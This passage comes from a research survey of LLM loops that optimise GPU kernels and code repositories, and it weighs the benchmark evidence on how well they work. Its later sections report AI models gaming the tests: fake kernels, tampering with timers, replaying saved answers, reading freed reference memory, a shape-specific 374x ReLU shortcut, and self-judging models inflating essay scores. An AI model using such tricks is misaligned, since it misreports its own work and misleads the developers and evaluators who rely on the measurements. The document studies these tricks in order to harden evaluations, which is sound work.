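To find out whether the programs themselves are improving, we need the speed of each round's own program. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AutoPass*, report both kinds of figure for a related task. AutoPass leaves the source code alone and chooses which optimisation steps the LLVM compiler applies, in what order and with what settings. These are the average speedups over LLVM's standard "-O3" setting, for a collection of 31 programs on an Intel processor:

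| Version measured | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best so far | 1.010 | 1.033 | 1.040 |
| Newest version | 1.010 | 1.016 | 1.020 |
| Newest version, no Evaluation Agent | 1.010 | 0.961 | 0.961 |

By round 3, the newest version of each program was on average only 2% faster than -O3. The other half of the reported 4% gain apparently came from keeping the best of three attempts.

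The Evaluation Agent performs much of a Judge's role by reading the running time, hardware counters and compiler messages, then explaining what went wrong and what to adjust. Without it, later rounds made the programs slower than the compiler's default. But the agent also decides whether to accept a new version or go back to the best one, so removing it takes away both the advice and a good starting point. Results varied widely between programs, and the gap between 1.020 and 0.961 is only about two standard errors.

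Three more rounds raised AutoPass's best result to only 1.044, so Li and colleagues stop at three. OpenTuner, a conventional search program, found better settings, reaching 1.057 with 500 trials, but it reached only 0.991 with three.

### Later rounds that did improve the program

*PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that later rounds can produce better programs. Its loop speeds up whole code repositories, such as NumPy, where the slow part may be several layers below the function the user calls. Before a coding agent starts, a profiler records where the program spends its time, and a separate model call summarises the results. The agent then edits files and submits a patch. The surrounding software rebuilds the repository, runs the tests the changes affect and times the result. It sends back either the errors or the new speedup with a fresh profile. The agent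 can submit up to five patches, and the system returns the fastest correct one.

On the GSO benchmark, which has 102 tasks from ten repositories, the average speedup of the submitted patches rose from 2.5 at the first submission to 6.4 at the fifth. When a task had no new patch, Deng and colleagues used its most recent one, so the average could have fallen if later patches were worse.

One task was to speed up NumPy's text-replacement function. The agent's first two patches added shortcuts and reached speedups of 1.40× and 2.36×. The new profiles still showed heavy overhead from creating an object for every piece of text, which no shortcut at that level could remove. The third patch added a dedicated C routine and reached 5.56×. The fourth removed a repeated length calculation and reached 5.87×, and the fifth fell to 5.85×.

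On a second benchmark, SWE-fficiency-Lite, many runs used up their money before the fifth submission. Deng and colleagues ran its 100 tasks with two spending limits:

| Submission | New patches, $5 limit | Average speedup, $5 limit | New patches, $10 limit | Average speedup, $10 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 1.697 | 98 | 2.727 |
| 2 | 69 | 2.486 | 84 | 3.492 |
| 3 | 40 | 2.638 | 67 | 3.888 |
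| 4 | 17 | 2.667 | 38 | 3.945 |
| 5 | 6 | 2.672 | 12 | 4.023 |

With the $5 limit, the average levels off after the third submission, but by then the agent could not afford another patch on most tasks, so the plateau is weak evidence that it had run out of ideas. With the limit doubled, the share of tasks on which PerfAgent matched a human expert rose only from 74% to 77%. That is a difference of three tasks, which could easily be noise with one run at each limit.

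### What makes a loop stall

A wrong diagnosis can waste several rounds, because the Coder works on something that isn't slowing the program down. Zhang and colleagues attribute the flat results on their linear-layer task to this problem. There, the Judge that received every profiler metric identified the wrong memory traffic as the bottleneck. Gai and colleagues provide broader evidence that a loop needs some diagnosis. Without profiling, 10% of their runs got stuck at PyTorch's speed, whereas none of the 62 runs they examined that used KernelPro's diagnostic tools did.

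The next measurement can show that a diagnosis was wrong. On a sorting program, AutoPass began by unrolling loops and combining operations very aggressively. The program became 0.8% slower, and misses in the processor's fastest cache more than doubled. The Evaluation Agent attributed this to the larger code and recommended milder settings. By round 3, the program was 2.8% faster than with -O3.

The advice may also be right but too hard for the Coder to carry out. This could explain the linear-layer example too, since the Judge had asked for a complicated fused kernel. In KernelPro's records, advice rarely led to a large gain. Warnings about register spills, where a thread runs out of registers and has to use slower memory, preceded a speedup of more than 1.5 times in 18% of cases, compared with 4% for advice on reading several values at once. Gai and colleagues attribute the low rates for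 memory advice to the difficulty of rearranging data, but some of that advice may have had a smaller potential speedup.

PerfAgent's results with two Coders are more direct. With GPT-5.1, its patches matched a human expert on 39.2% of GSO tasks, compared with 19.6% for OpenHands, an ordinary coding agent. With the weaker Kimi-K2, the figures were 5.9% and 3.9%, a difference of two tasks. Deng and colleagues say that open-source models struggled to pick out what mattered in the profile and to make the changes it indicated. The Coder's inability to use feedback may also explain why the correctness of TVM IR programs fell over several rounds.

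A repair could undo an earlier speed gain, but the evidence for this is indirect. CudaForge's repair prompt contains instructions to fix the error and doesn't mention speed. The easiest fix may be to remove the optimisation that caused the bug, and the next round would start from the slower kernel. Zhang and colleagues did not count how often this happened. In PerfAgent, adding test failures to feedback that otherwise contained only running times raised the correctness rate on GSO from 91.2% to 96.1%, but lowered the share of tasks with a speedup of at least 1.2 from 67.6% to 47.1%. The agent may have chosen safer changes after seeing the failures. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, however, the share with that speedup stayed at 64%.

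Gai and colleagues noticed their Coder repeating old mistakes, losing useful discoveries and cycling between similar strategies, so they added a memory. After each iteration, a separate model call records errors, successful techniques and general lessons, and the Coder receives these notes in its next prompt.

The memory made no significant difference to the final result. The geometric mean speedup was 1.82 with it and 1.72 without it (p = 0.18). The 90% confidence interval runs from a 6% loss to a 20% gain, so a useful effect remains possible. Results were better with the memory on nine tasks, worse on seven and tied on 20. It may have helped early on, when the speedup after ten candidate programs was 1.42 with it and 1.36 without it (p = 0.07). Forgetting clearly happens, but on this evidence it isn't usually why a loop stalls. In MaxCode, showing the Coder its full history did help, usually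 in combination with critiques.

The best-supported cause of stalling is committing to one approach. A loop that always rewrites the same kernel can improve its details for many rounds without trying a different algorithm or data layout. Claude Opus 4.5 did this on KernelAgent's matrix-vector example, and the LLMs that Redko and colleagues tested also tended to search close to their best point.

### Searching a tree of kernels

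Tree search keeps earlier kernels available, so that a loop can abandon one line of attack and return to another. In KernelPro, each node of the tree is a complete program that the system has tried to compile and run. Rewriting a program adds a branch below it. Each program earns a reward equal to the natural logarithm of its speedup, or −2 for wrong output and −3 if it crashes or doesn't compile. To decide which branch to follow, the system calculates a score for each child $c$ of a node:

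$$\text{score}(c) = \bar{r}_c + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N_c}}$$

Here $\bar{r}_c$ is the average reward in that branch, and $N_c$ and $N_{\text{parent}}$ count the visits to the child and its parent. The first term favours branches with fast kernels, and the second favours those with few visits. Suppose one branch has an average reward of 0.69 (a speedup of 2) after eight visits, and another has 0.41 (a speedup of 1.5) after one. If their parent has had ten visits, the scores are about 1.45 and 2.55, so the search tries the slower but less explored branch.

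After nine visits, the search allows a working kernel up to nine rewrites but a broken one only six, because Gai and colleagues found more ways to improve a good kernel than to repair a bad one. The search abandons a broken kernel if its first three repairs all fail. It can also return to the root of the tree and write an entirely new program.

They compared tree search with greedy refinement, which rewrites the best kernel so far and starts over after repeated failures. Both methods had the same diagnostic tools and 60 candidate programs per run, with 15 runs per task. Tree search reached a geometric mean speedup of 4.60, against 3.65 for greedy refinement (p = 0.004). It did better on 29 tasks and worse on eight. The team describes this as a 42-task test, but its published percentages fit only 37 tasks, which is also the sum of the wins and losses.

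A few tasks strongly influenced the averages. Tree search reached 25.0 against greedy refinement's 2.5 on one task, 8.0 against 1.0 on another, and 25.0 against 4.2 on a third. On a logarithmic scale, those three gaps equal roughly two thirds of the overall gain. But tree search won on 29 tasks and greedy refinement on eight, so the advantage doesn't rest on those three alone.

Greedy refinement also had a large win, 9.1 against 1.1. Gai and colleagues think it does better when a task has one good approach and exploring alternatives wastes attempts. Either method may also have happened to find a trick that the other missed. The greedy version already returned to its best kernel and could start again, whereas CudaForge always continues from its latest program, so tree search may add more to CudaForge than it did in this test.

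### More rounds or fresh attempts

Another way to avoid getting stuck is to run the agent several times from scratch. In the kernel experiments described earlier, feedback usually did better than independent sampling. Deng and colleagues made a similar comparison on whole repositories, running OpenHands five times per task with GPT-5.1. An oracle then picked the best patch using the benchmark's hidden tests, which a real user wouldn't have.

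| Benchmark and method | Cost per task | Correct | At least 1.2 times faster | Matched the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO, best of five | $11.01 | 99.0% | 67.6% | 26.5% |
| GSO, PerfAgent | $2.88 | 96.1% | 77.5% | 39.2% |
| SWE-fficiency-Lite, best of five | $9.91 | 99% | 93% | 68% |
| SWE-fficiency-Lite, PerfAgent | $4.25 | 90% | 83% | 74% |

A patch matches the expert if it passes the tests and achieves at least 95% of the speedup from a human expert's patch. The last column also leaves out patches that the team's detector flagged as cheating.

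The five independent OpenHands attempts cost more than PerfAgent. The same money would have covered only about 1.3 OpenHands attempts per task on GSO and 2.1 on SWE-fficiency-Lite. PerfAgent still matched the expert more often on both benchmarks. The five attempts more often produced a correct patch, and on SWE-fficiency-Lite they also more often found a modest speedup. Refinement seems most useful for turning a modest improvement into a large one.

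Deng and colleagues conclude that the gains come from better feedback, not extra computation. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion requires, because PerfAgent runs on Mini-SWE-Agent, a different agent from OpenHands. A cleaner test would run Mini-SWE-Agent five times with the initial profile and no feedback between attempts.

PerfAgent's ablation shows that the content of the feedback matters. A version that received only running times between submissions matched the expert on 29.4% of GSO tasks, slightly more than the best of five OpenHands runs. On SWE-fficiency-Lite it reached 46%, far below the 68% from best-of-five OpenHands, so repeated rounds with limited feedback can do worse than fresh attempts. Adding profiles raised the version's two figures to 34.4% and 57%, and also adding test results raised them to the full PerfAgent's 39.2% and 74%.

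### When another round is worth its price

Another round of CudaForge costs about three cents in model fees. Suppose it has a 10% chance of making a kernel 1.5 times as fast. The expected saving is about 3.3% of the kernel's future running cost, so the round pays for itself if the kernel would otherwise use more than about 90 cents of GPU time. For a kernel in a widely used model, almost any chance of improvement justifies the fee. It is harder to decide whether to spend it on refining the current program or on starting a new one.

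Refinement looks like the better choice as long as each new profile points to a different bottleneck and the Coder can act on it, as in the NumPy example. If several repairs of the same program fail, KernelPro's results suggest that it is better to go back to an earlier kernel or write a new one. The same applies when a kernel works but has stopped getting faster, unless it is already close to the hardware's limit. None of this helps much if the Coder can't implement the advice, and switching to a stronger Coder is then probably the better option.

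A fixed number of rounds suits these conditions poorly. Twenty extra rounds brought no improvement on CudaForge's typical task, while the production kernel needed 16 iterations just to overtake the original. Stopping early on the first kind of task and using the saved rounds on the second would make sense, but none of these teams tested such a rule against a fixed limit at the same total cost.

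## How far the measured gains can be trusted

CudaForge's Judge gives correctness or optimisation feedback depending on the test result, so a wrong program that passes gets advice on speed instead of on fixing the error. The Judge still has the PyTorch reference in its prompt and might detect the error, but its optimisation reply has no field for reporting one.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, found a bug of this kind in a kernel by GPT-5.5. The kernel needed the variance of a set of numbers and calculated it as

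$$\text{Var}(x) = \overline{x^2} - \bar{x}^2$$

The formula is algebraically correct and needs only one pass over the data, but subtracting two large, nearly equal floating-point numbers can leave mostly rounding error. On KernelBench's standard inputs, which lie between 0 and 1, the kernel's error stayed below 0.0001. When the team tripled the inputs, the error reached 0.236. A Judge looking for ways to reduce memory reads could easily recommend this formula, and the kernel would pass the standard test.

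Returning the fastest passing program makes the problem worse, because leaving out work saves time. If nine rounds produce kernels that do all the required work, with speedups of up to 1.5, and a tenth round produces one that does almost nothing but still passes, the loop returns the tenth kernel.

### Ways to score well without doing the task

The simplest shortcut is to call PyTorch's own code instead of writing a kernel. Zhang and colleagues, who developed CudaForge, examined the published results of CUDA-L1, a system that another team trained with reinforcement learning. They found that nine of the ten programs with the largest reported speedups contained no custom CUDA kernel. They call programs that fall back on PyTorch's code "fake kernels", and they checked all of CudaForge's kernels by hand to exclude them. Rearranging PyTorch calls can still make a program faster, which may be all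 a user wants, but it doesn't show that a model can write kernels.

*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes fakes that are harder to spot, in which a program defines a kernel but never runs it, runs one but ignores its output, or uses one only to copy a result that PyTorch has already computed. The study used software to trace whether the custom code could affect the answer, and a model to review the programs.

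Other shortcuts target the test harness. A program can hide work from the timer, or save its answers during the correctness check and replay them during timing. It can also pass the check by reading the reference's answer from memory that the harness has freed. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) blocks this last shortcut by keeping the reference output in memory until the check ends. It also instructs the agent to optimise honestly, but the developers don't rely on that instruction for enforcement.

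Automatic checks in *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares kernels with hardware limits, rejected 589 agent submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common reason was computing in lower precision than the task required (6.4% of all submissions). Other reasons were tampering with the timing functions (3.3%), hiding work from the timer (2.5%) and replaying saved answers (1.6%).

Whether lower precision is cheating depends on the rules. KernelPro's developers, Gai and colleagues, count it as an optimisation. On one task, switching to a fused 16-bit matrix multiplication raised the speedup from 4.11× to 11.49× in a single iteration.

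Testing a kernel inside a complete application removes many opportunities to hide work from the timer. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs generated kernels inside software that serves language models and measures how quickly the model produces text. Work that a kernel timer would miss then either adds to the measured time or finishes too late and corrupts the output.

### robust-kbench and the contaminated tasks

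Some large speedups come from flaws in the benchmark tasks. Lange and colleagues' own system averaged a 3.13× speedup on KernelBench Levels 1 and 2, but 1.49× after they removed the tasks they considered contaminated.

In two examples, the generated kernel computes the right answer, but its speedup mostly reflects waste in the reference program. The first task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off the diagonal. The reference does a full matrix multiplication, while the generated kernel only scales each row and is 51 times as fast. The second task applies softmax to a single number, which always gives 1. The generated kernel writes 1 without computing the softmax and is 124 times as fast.

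The filter removed 19 of the 100 Level 1 tasks and about 70 of the 100 Level 2 tasks. Lange and colleagues excluded tasks whose outputs were tiny, barely varied or hardly depended on the input, but they removed most of the Level 2 tasks only because Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the reference inefficient. One of these was a matrix multiplication followed by an addition and a ReLU, an ordinary candidate for fusion. Removing such tasks would lower the average even if no kernel had exploited anything, so the system can probably do better than 1.49.

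This also undermines CudaForge's comparison with that system. The 1.49 that Zhang and colleagues cite for it appears to be the filtered figure, while CudaForge's 1.78 covers all 200 tasks. Without the filter, the other system's figure is 3.13, so CudaForge's reported lead in speed disappears. The two teams used different GPUs, so this doesn't show which system is better.

Lange and colleagues then built a new benchmark, robust-kbench, with tasks from a small image classifier, the ResNet-18 network and the Llama language model. It tests kernels with several sets of starting weights and input settings, and times them in more than one way. It also covers some backward passes, the calculations used to train a network. Their system reached speedups of up to 2.5 times on forward passes and smaller speedups on backward passes. Two of the simpler kernels lost performance on input shapes the system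 had not optimised for, while a kernel for a ResNet block kept its advantage.

### What KernelBench-Verified found

Zhang, Yu and colleagues, from Meta and Stanford, retested seven recent models on KernelBench. Each model made five separate attempts at each task, and the fastest correct one counted. The best model, GPT-5.5, had a geometric mean speedup of 1.43 under the standard procedure but 0.88 under a stricter one. Under the stricter procedure, no model matched PyTorch's speed on average at any KernelBench level.

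The team switched on TF32 in the PyTorch reference, a one-line change that lets the GPU's tensor cores do 32-bit matrix multiplications at slightly reduced precision. They also tested every kernel on four versions of the inputs: the originals, and the same numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1.

Making the baseline fairer by switching on TF32 reduced the measured speedups more than the extra tests did. On Level 2, TF32 cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. On Level 1, the extra tests cut it from 1.37 to 1.17 and TF32 cut it to 0.90.

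The most striking shortcut was in a ReLU task where all the standard inputs are positive, so ReLU changes nothing. GPT-5.5's program returned the input untouched if it had the benchmark's exact shape, for a reported speedup of 374x. It ran a proper kernel for any other shape, so testing different shapes would not have exposed the shortcut. Among 100 tasks, one 374x result raises the geometric mean by about 6% and adds about 3.7 to the arithmetic mean.

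The fall from 1.43 to 0.88 is therefore mostly due to the PyTorch baseline rather than cheating. GPT-5.5 had often beaten a version of PyTorch that wasn't using tensor cores, the fastest part of the chip. When the team repeated the test in a 16-bit format, for which PyTorch uses tensor cores by default, GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 on Level 2, mainly through fusion.

The baseline also matters for KernelPro, because some of its largest gains came from moving matrix multiplications onto the tensor cores. If Gai and colleagues left PyTorch at its default setting, a user could have got part of those gains by changing one line of code.

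Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested single attempts, not loops with a Judge, so their correction does not apply directly to CudaForge or KernelPro. They expect that retesting published systems would lead to substantially different conclusions. They also warn that in a loop, if the feedback reveals which hidden tests failed, the model can adjust its program to those tests without fixing the underlying bug. A Judge that reads the error log could pass on this information, so the final check should use tests whose results never reach the Judge or the Coder.

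The team also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 read the 453 kernels that passed every test and still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and manual review confirmed four. One of the four multiplied each row of a table by the wrong number. It passed because the task's only output was an average over about a billion random entries, and the error barely changed that average.

At least 12 of the 453 kernels (2.6%) were wrong, not just four. Claude alone flagged the other eight, which the team says used incorrect algebra but stayed within the tolerance.

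A Judge could review passing programs this way in every round if prompted to, but its assessments would still need checking. In Lange and colleagues' system, the three checking models were right about 82% of the time on compilation errors, 80% on memory errors and 73% on numerical errors.

### How close is close enough

Tests like these usually accept an output $o$ in place of the reference value $r$ if

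$$|o - r| \le a + b\,|r|$$

where $a$ is the absolute tolerance and $b$ the relative one. CudaForge uses a tolerance of 0.0001. KernelPro uses 0.01 for $a$ and 0.001 for $b$. For a reference value of 1, KernelPro allows an error of 0.011, while CudaForge allows 0.0002 if it applies its figure to both terms.

An absolute tolerance of 0.01 is too loose when the correct outputs are small. Lange and colleagues found several KernelBench tasks, including a softmax, whose outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01. On those tasks, a program that returned only zeros would pass KernelPro's test, though there is no evidence that any of KernelPro's kernels did this.

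A stricter tolerance can also make the measured speedup misleading. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues tightened theirs from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's correctness rate on Level 1 fell from 99% to 83%. Its average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25, even though no kernel had become faster. The stricter test mostly rejected kernels that add up very long lists of numbers, where harmless rounding differences build up. Those kernels tended to be slow, so excluding them raised the average.

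KernelBench's default tolerance is unclear. *The FM Agent* (2025) describes tightening it from 0.01 to 0.0001, whereas Zhang, Yu and colleagues give 0.0001 as the default. The two papers may be referring to different versions of the benchmark.

### Why the published speedups cannot be ranked

| System | Tasks | GPU | Absolute tolerance | PyTorch baseline | Type of average | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
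| CudaForge | Level 2 | RTX 6000 | 0.0001 | Eager mode | Mean | 2.10 |
| KernelPro | Level 2 | A100 | 0.01 | Eager mode | Geometric mean | 4.69 |
| Lange and colleagues | Levels 1 and 2 | H100 | 0.00001 | Eager mode | Average | 3.13 |
| GPT-5.5 in KernelBench-Verified | Level 2, 97 tasks | H200 | 0.001 | Eager mode with TF32 | Geometric mean, correct kernels only | 0.85 |

Any one of these differences can outweigh the gap between two systems. In the Level 2 comparison in *LLM4LLM* (2026), CUDA-L1 has a mean speedup of 3.55 on an A100 and 6.64 on an H100. KernelBlaster has a mean speedup of 10.22 but a geometric mean of 2.59. Its fast₁ is 84.85% and its correctness rate is 81%, which is impossible if both are shares of all tasks.

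Gai and colleagues warn that differences in hardware, tasks and averages limit comparisons between systems, but they still claim the best results on all three levels. They label their main evidence, a comparison with KernelBlaster, as A100 results, but their appendix lists KernelBlaster's figures as coming from an H100.

They do provide a useful check on their own averages. They recalculated KernelPro's geometric means after capping each task's speedup, so that with a cap of 5, for instance, a speedup of 200 counts as 5:

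| Level | No cap | Cap 100 | Cap 50 | Cap 20 | Cap 10 | Cap 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.42 | 2.42 | 2.42 | 2.42 | 2.34 | 2.09 |
| 2 | 4.69 | 4.26 | 3.99 | 3.62 | 3.25 | 2.61 |
| 3 | 5.30 | 5.08 | 4.95 | 4.66 | 4.31 | 3.57 |

The Level 2 figures imply that ten of the 100 tasks had speedups above 50. Raising the cap from 50 to 100 increases the geometric mean from 3.99 to 4.26, which multiplies the product of the 100 speedups by $(4.26/3.99)^{100}$, or about 700. Each task above 50 can contribute at most a factor of 2, and nine factors of 2 make only 512, so at least ten tasks exceeded 50. Raising the cap from 20 to 50 multiplies the product by about 17,000. Each task above 50 contributes a factor of 2.5, and eleven of those would make almost 24,000, so at most ten tasks exceeded 50.

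Exactly ten tasks therefore had speedups above 50, with a geometric mean of about 250. The geometric mean for the other 90 tasks is about 3.0, which is still a large gain and describes KernelPro's usual performance on Level 2 much better than 4.69 does.

Gai and colleagues attribute the extreme values to very inefficient reference programs. Three Level 2 tasks are likely examples, because their output is always zero. Zhang, Yu and colleagues excluded these tasks from their own test. In Task 83, one step replaces every positive number with zero and the next replaces every negative number with zero. GPT-5.5 used this to write a program that just returns zeros, for a speedup of 235.

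Task 83 also produced CUDA-L1's top reported speedup, 120.3, and is one of the 250 tasks on which Zhang and colleagues tested CudaForge. Checking kernels by hand wouldn't remove such a result, because the task's correct output is zero. A speedup of 120 on this one task would add about 1.2 to a Level 2 mean, and CudaForge's Level 2 mean is 2.10.

### When a model's score becomes the target

Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. CudaForge's Judge gives advice but no score, so bad advice can waste a round but can't make a slow kernel look fast. KernelPro borrows part of its tree search from a method in which a model scores its own answers, but replaces those scores with measured speedups. This prevents the Coder from succeeding just because another model rates its code highly. Gai and colleagues say it eliminates the risk of reward hacking,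 but the ReLU program shows that a model can exploit measured speedups too.

The risk is greater when a model's judgement decides which answer wins or what another model learns. For example, Gandhi and colleagues trained their critic to write critiques that another model preferred. StitchCUDA's rubrics are meant to discourage shortcuts during training, but they too depend on the person or model that applies them.

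*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen without any training. A model revised 23 college application essays over five rounds, while a second call to the same model scored each draft from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. Human readers later scored the drafts using the same criteria, without knowing how each essay had developed.

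When GPT-3.5 both revised and judged the essays, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones. Human readers saw little improvement after the first few revisions, and their scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both sets of scores kept rising. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one essay at a time and took no part in the revisions, gave scores close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came from the repeated exchange and not simply from using a model as a judge.

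When the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores diverged from human scores, more so with three shared rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the criteria in the same way. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and human scores for its later drafts rose.

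This gives some support to CudaForge's practice of giving the Coder and Judge different prompts and no conversation history. But the experiment used essays, which have no objective test, and models that are now very old.

Later work has mostly treated the problem as a reason not to let a model make the final decision. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) cites the essay experiment among the closest precedents for one of the classes of failure it describes, and argues for fixed, rule-based checks around model judges. It also proposes splitting the evaluation among three models: one that gathers facts without scoring, one that argues for the answer, and one that challenges it under mandatory limits on the score.

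*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) cites two July 2026 studies of judges that have no reference answer. Zhou studies answers that become more convincing without becoming more correct, and Chalamalasetti and Vajjala study judges that are too generous. A kernel loop can avoid this weakness because it always has a reference answer in the original PyTorch program. It can compare each kernel with that program on inputs the Coder has never seen, and let the result overrule the Judge.
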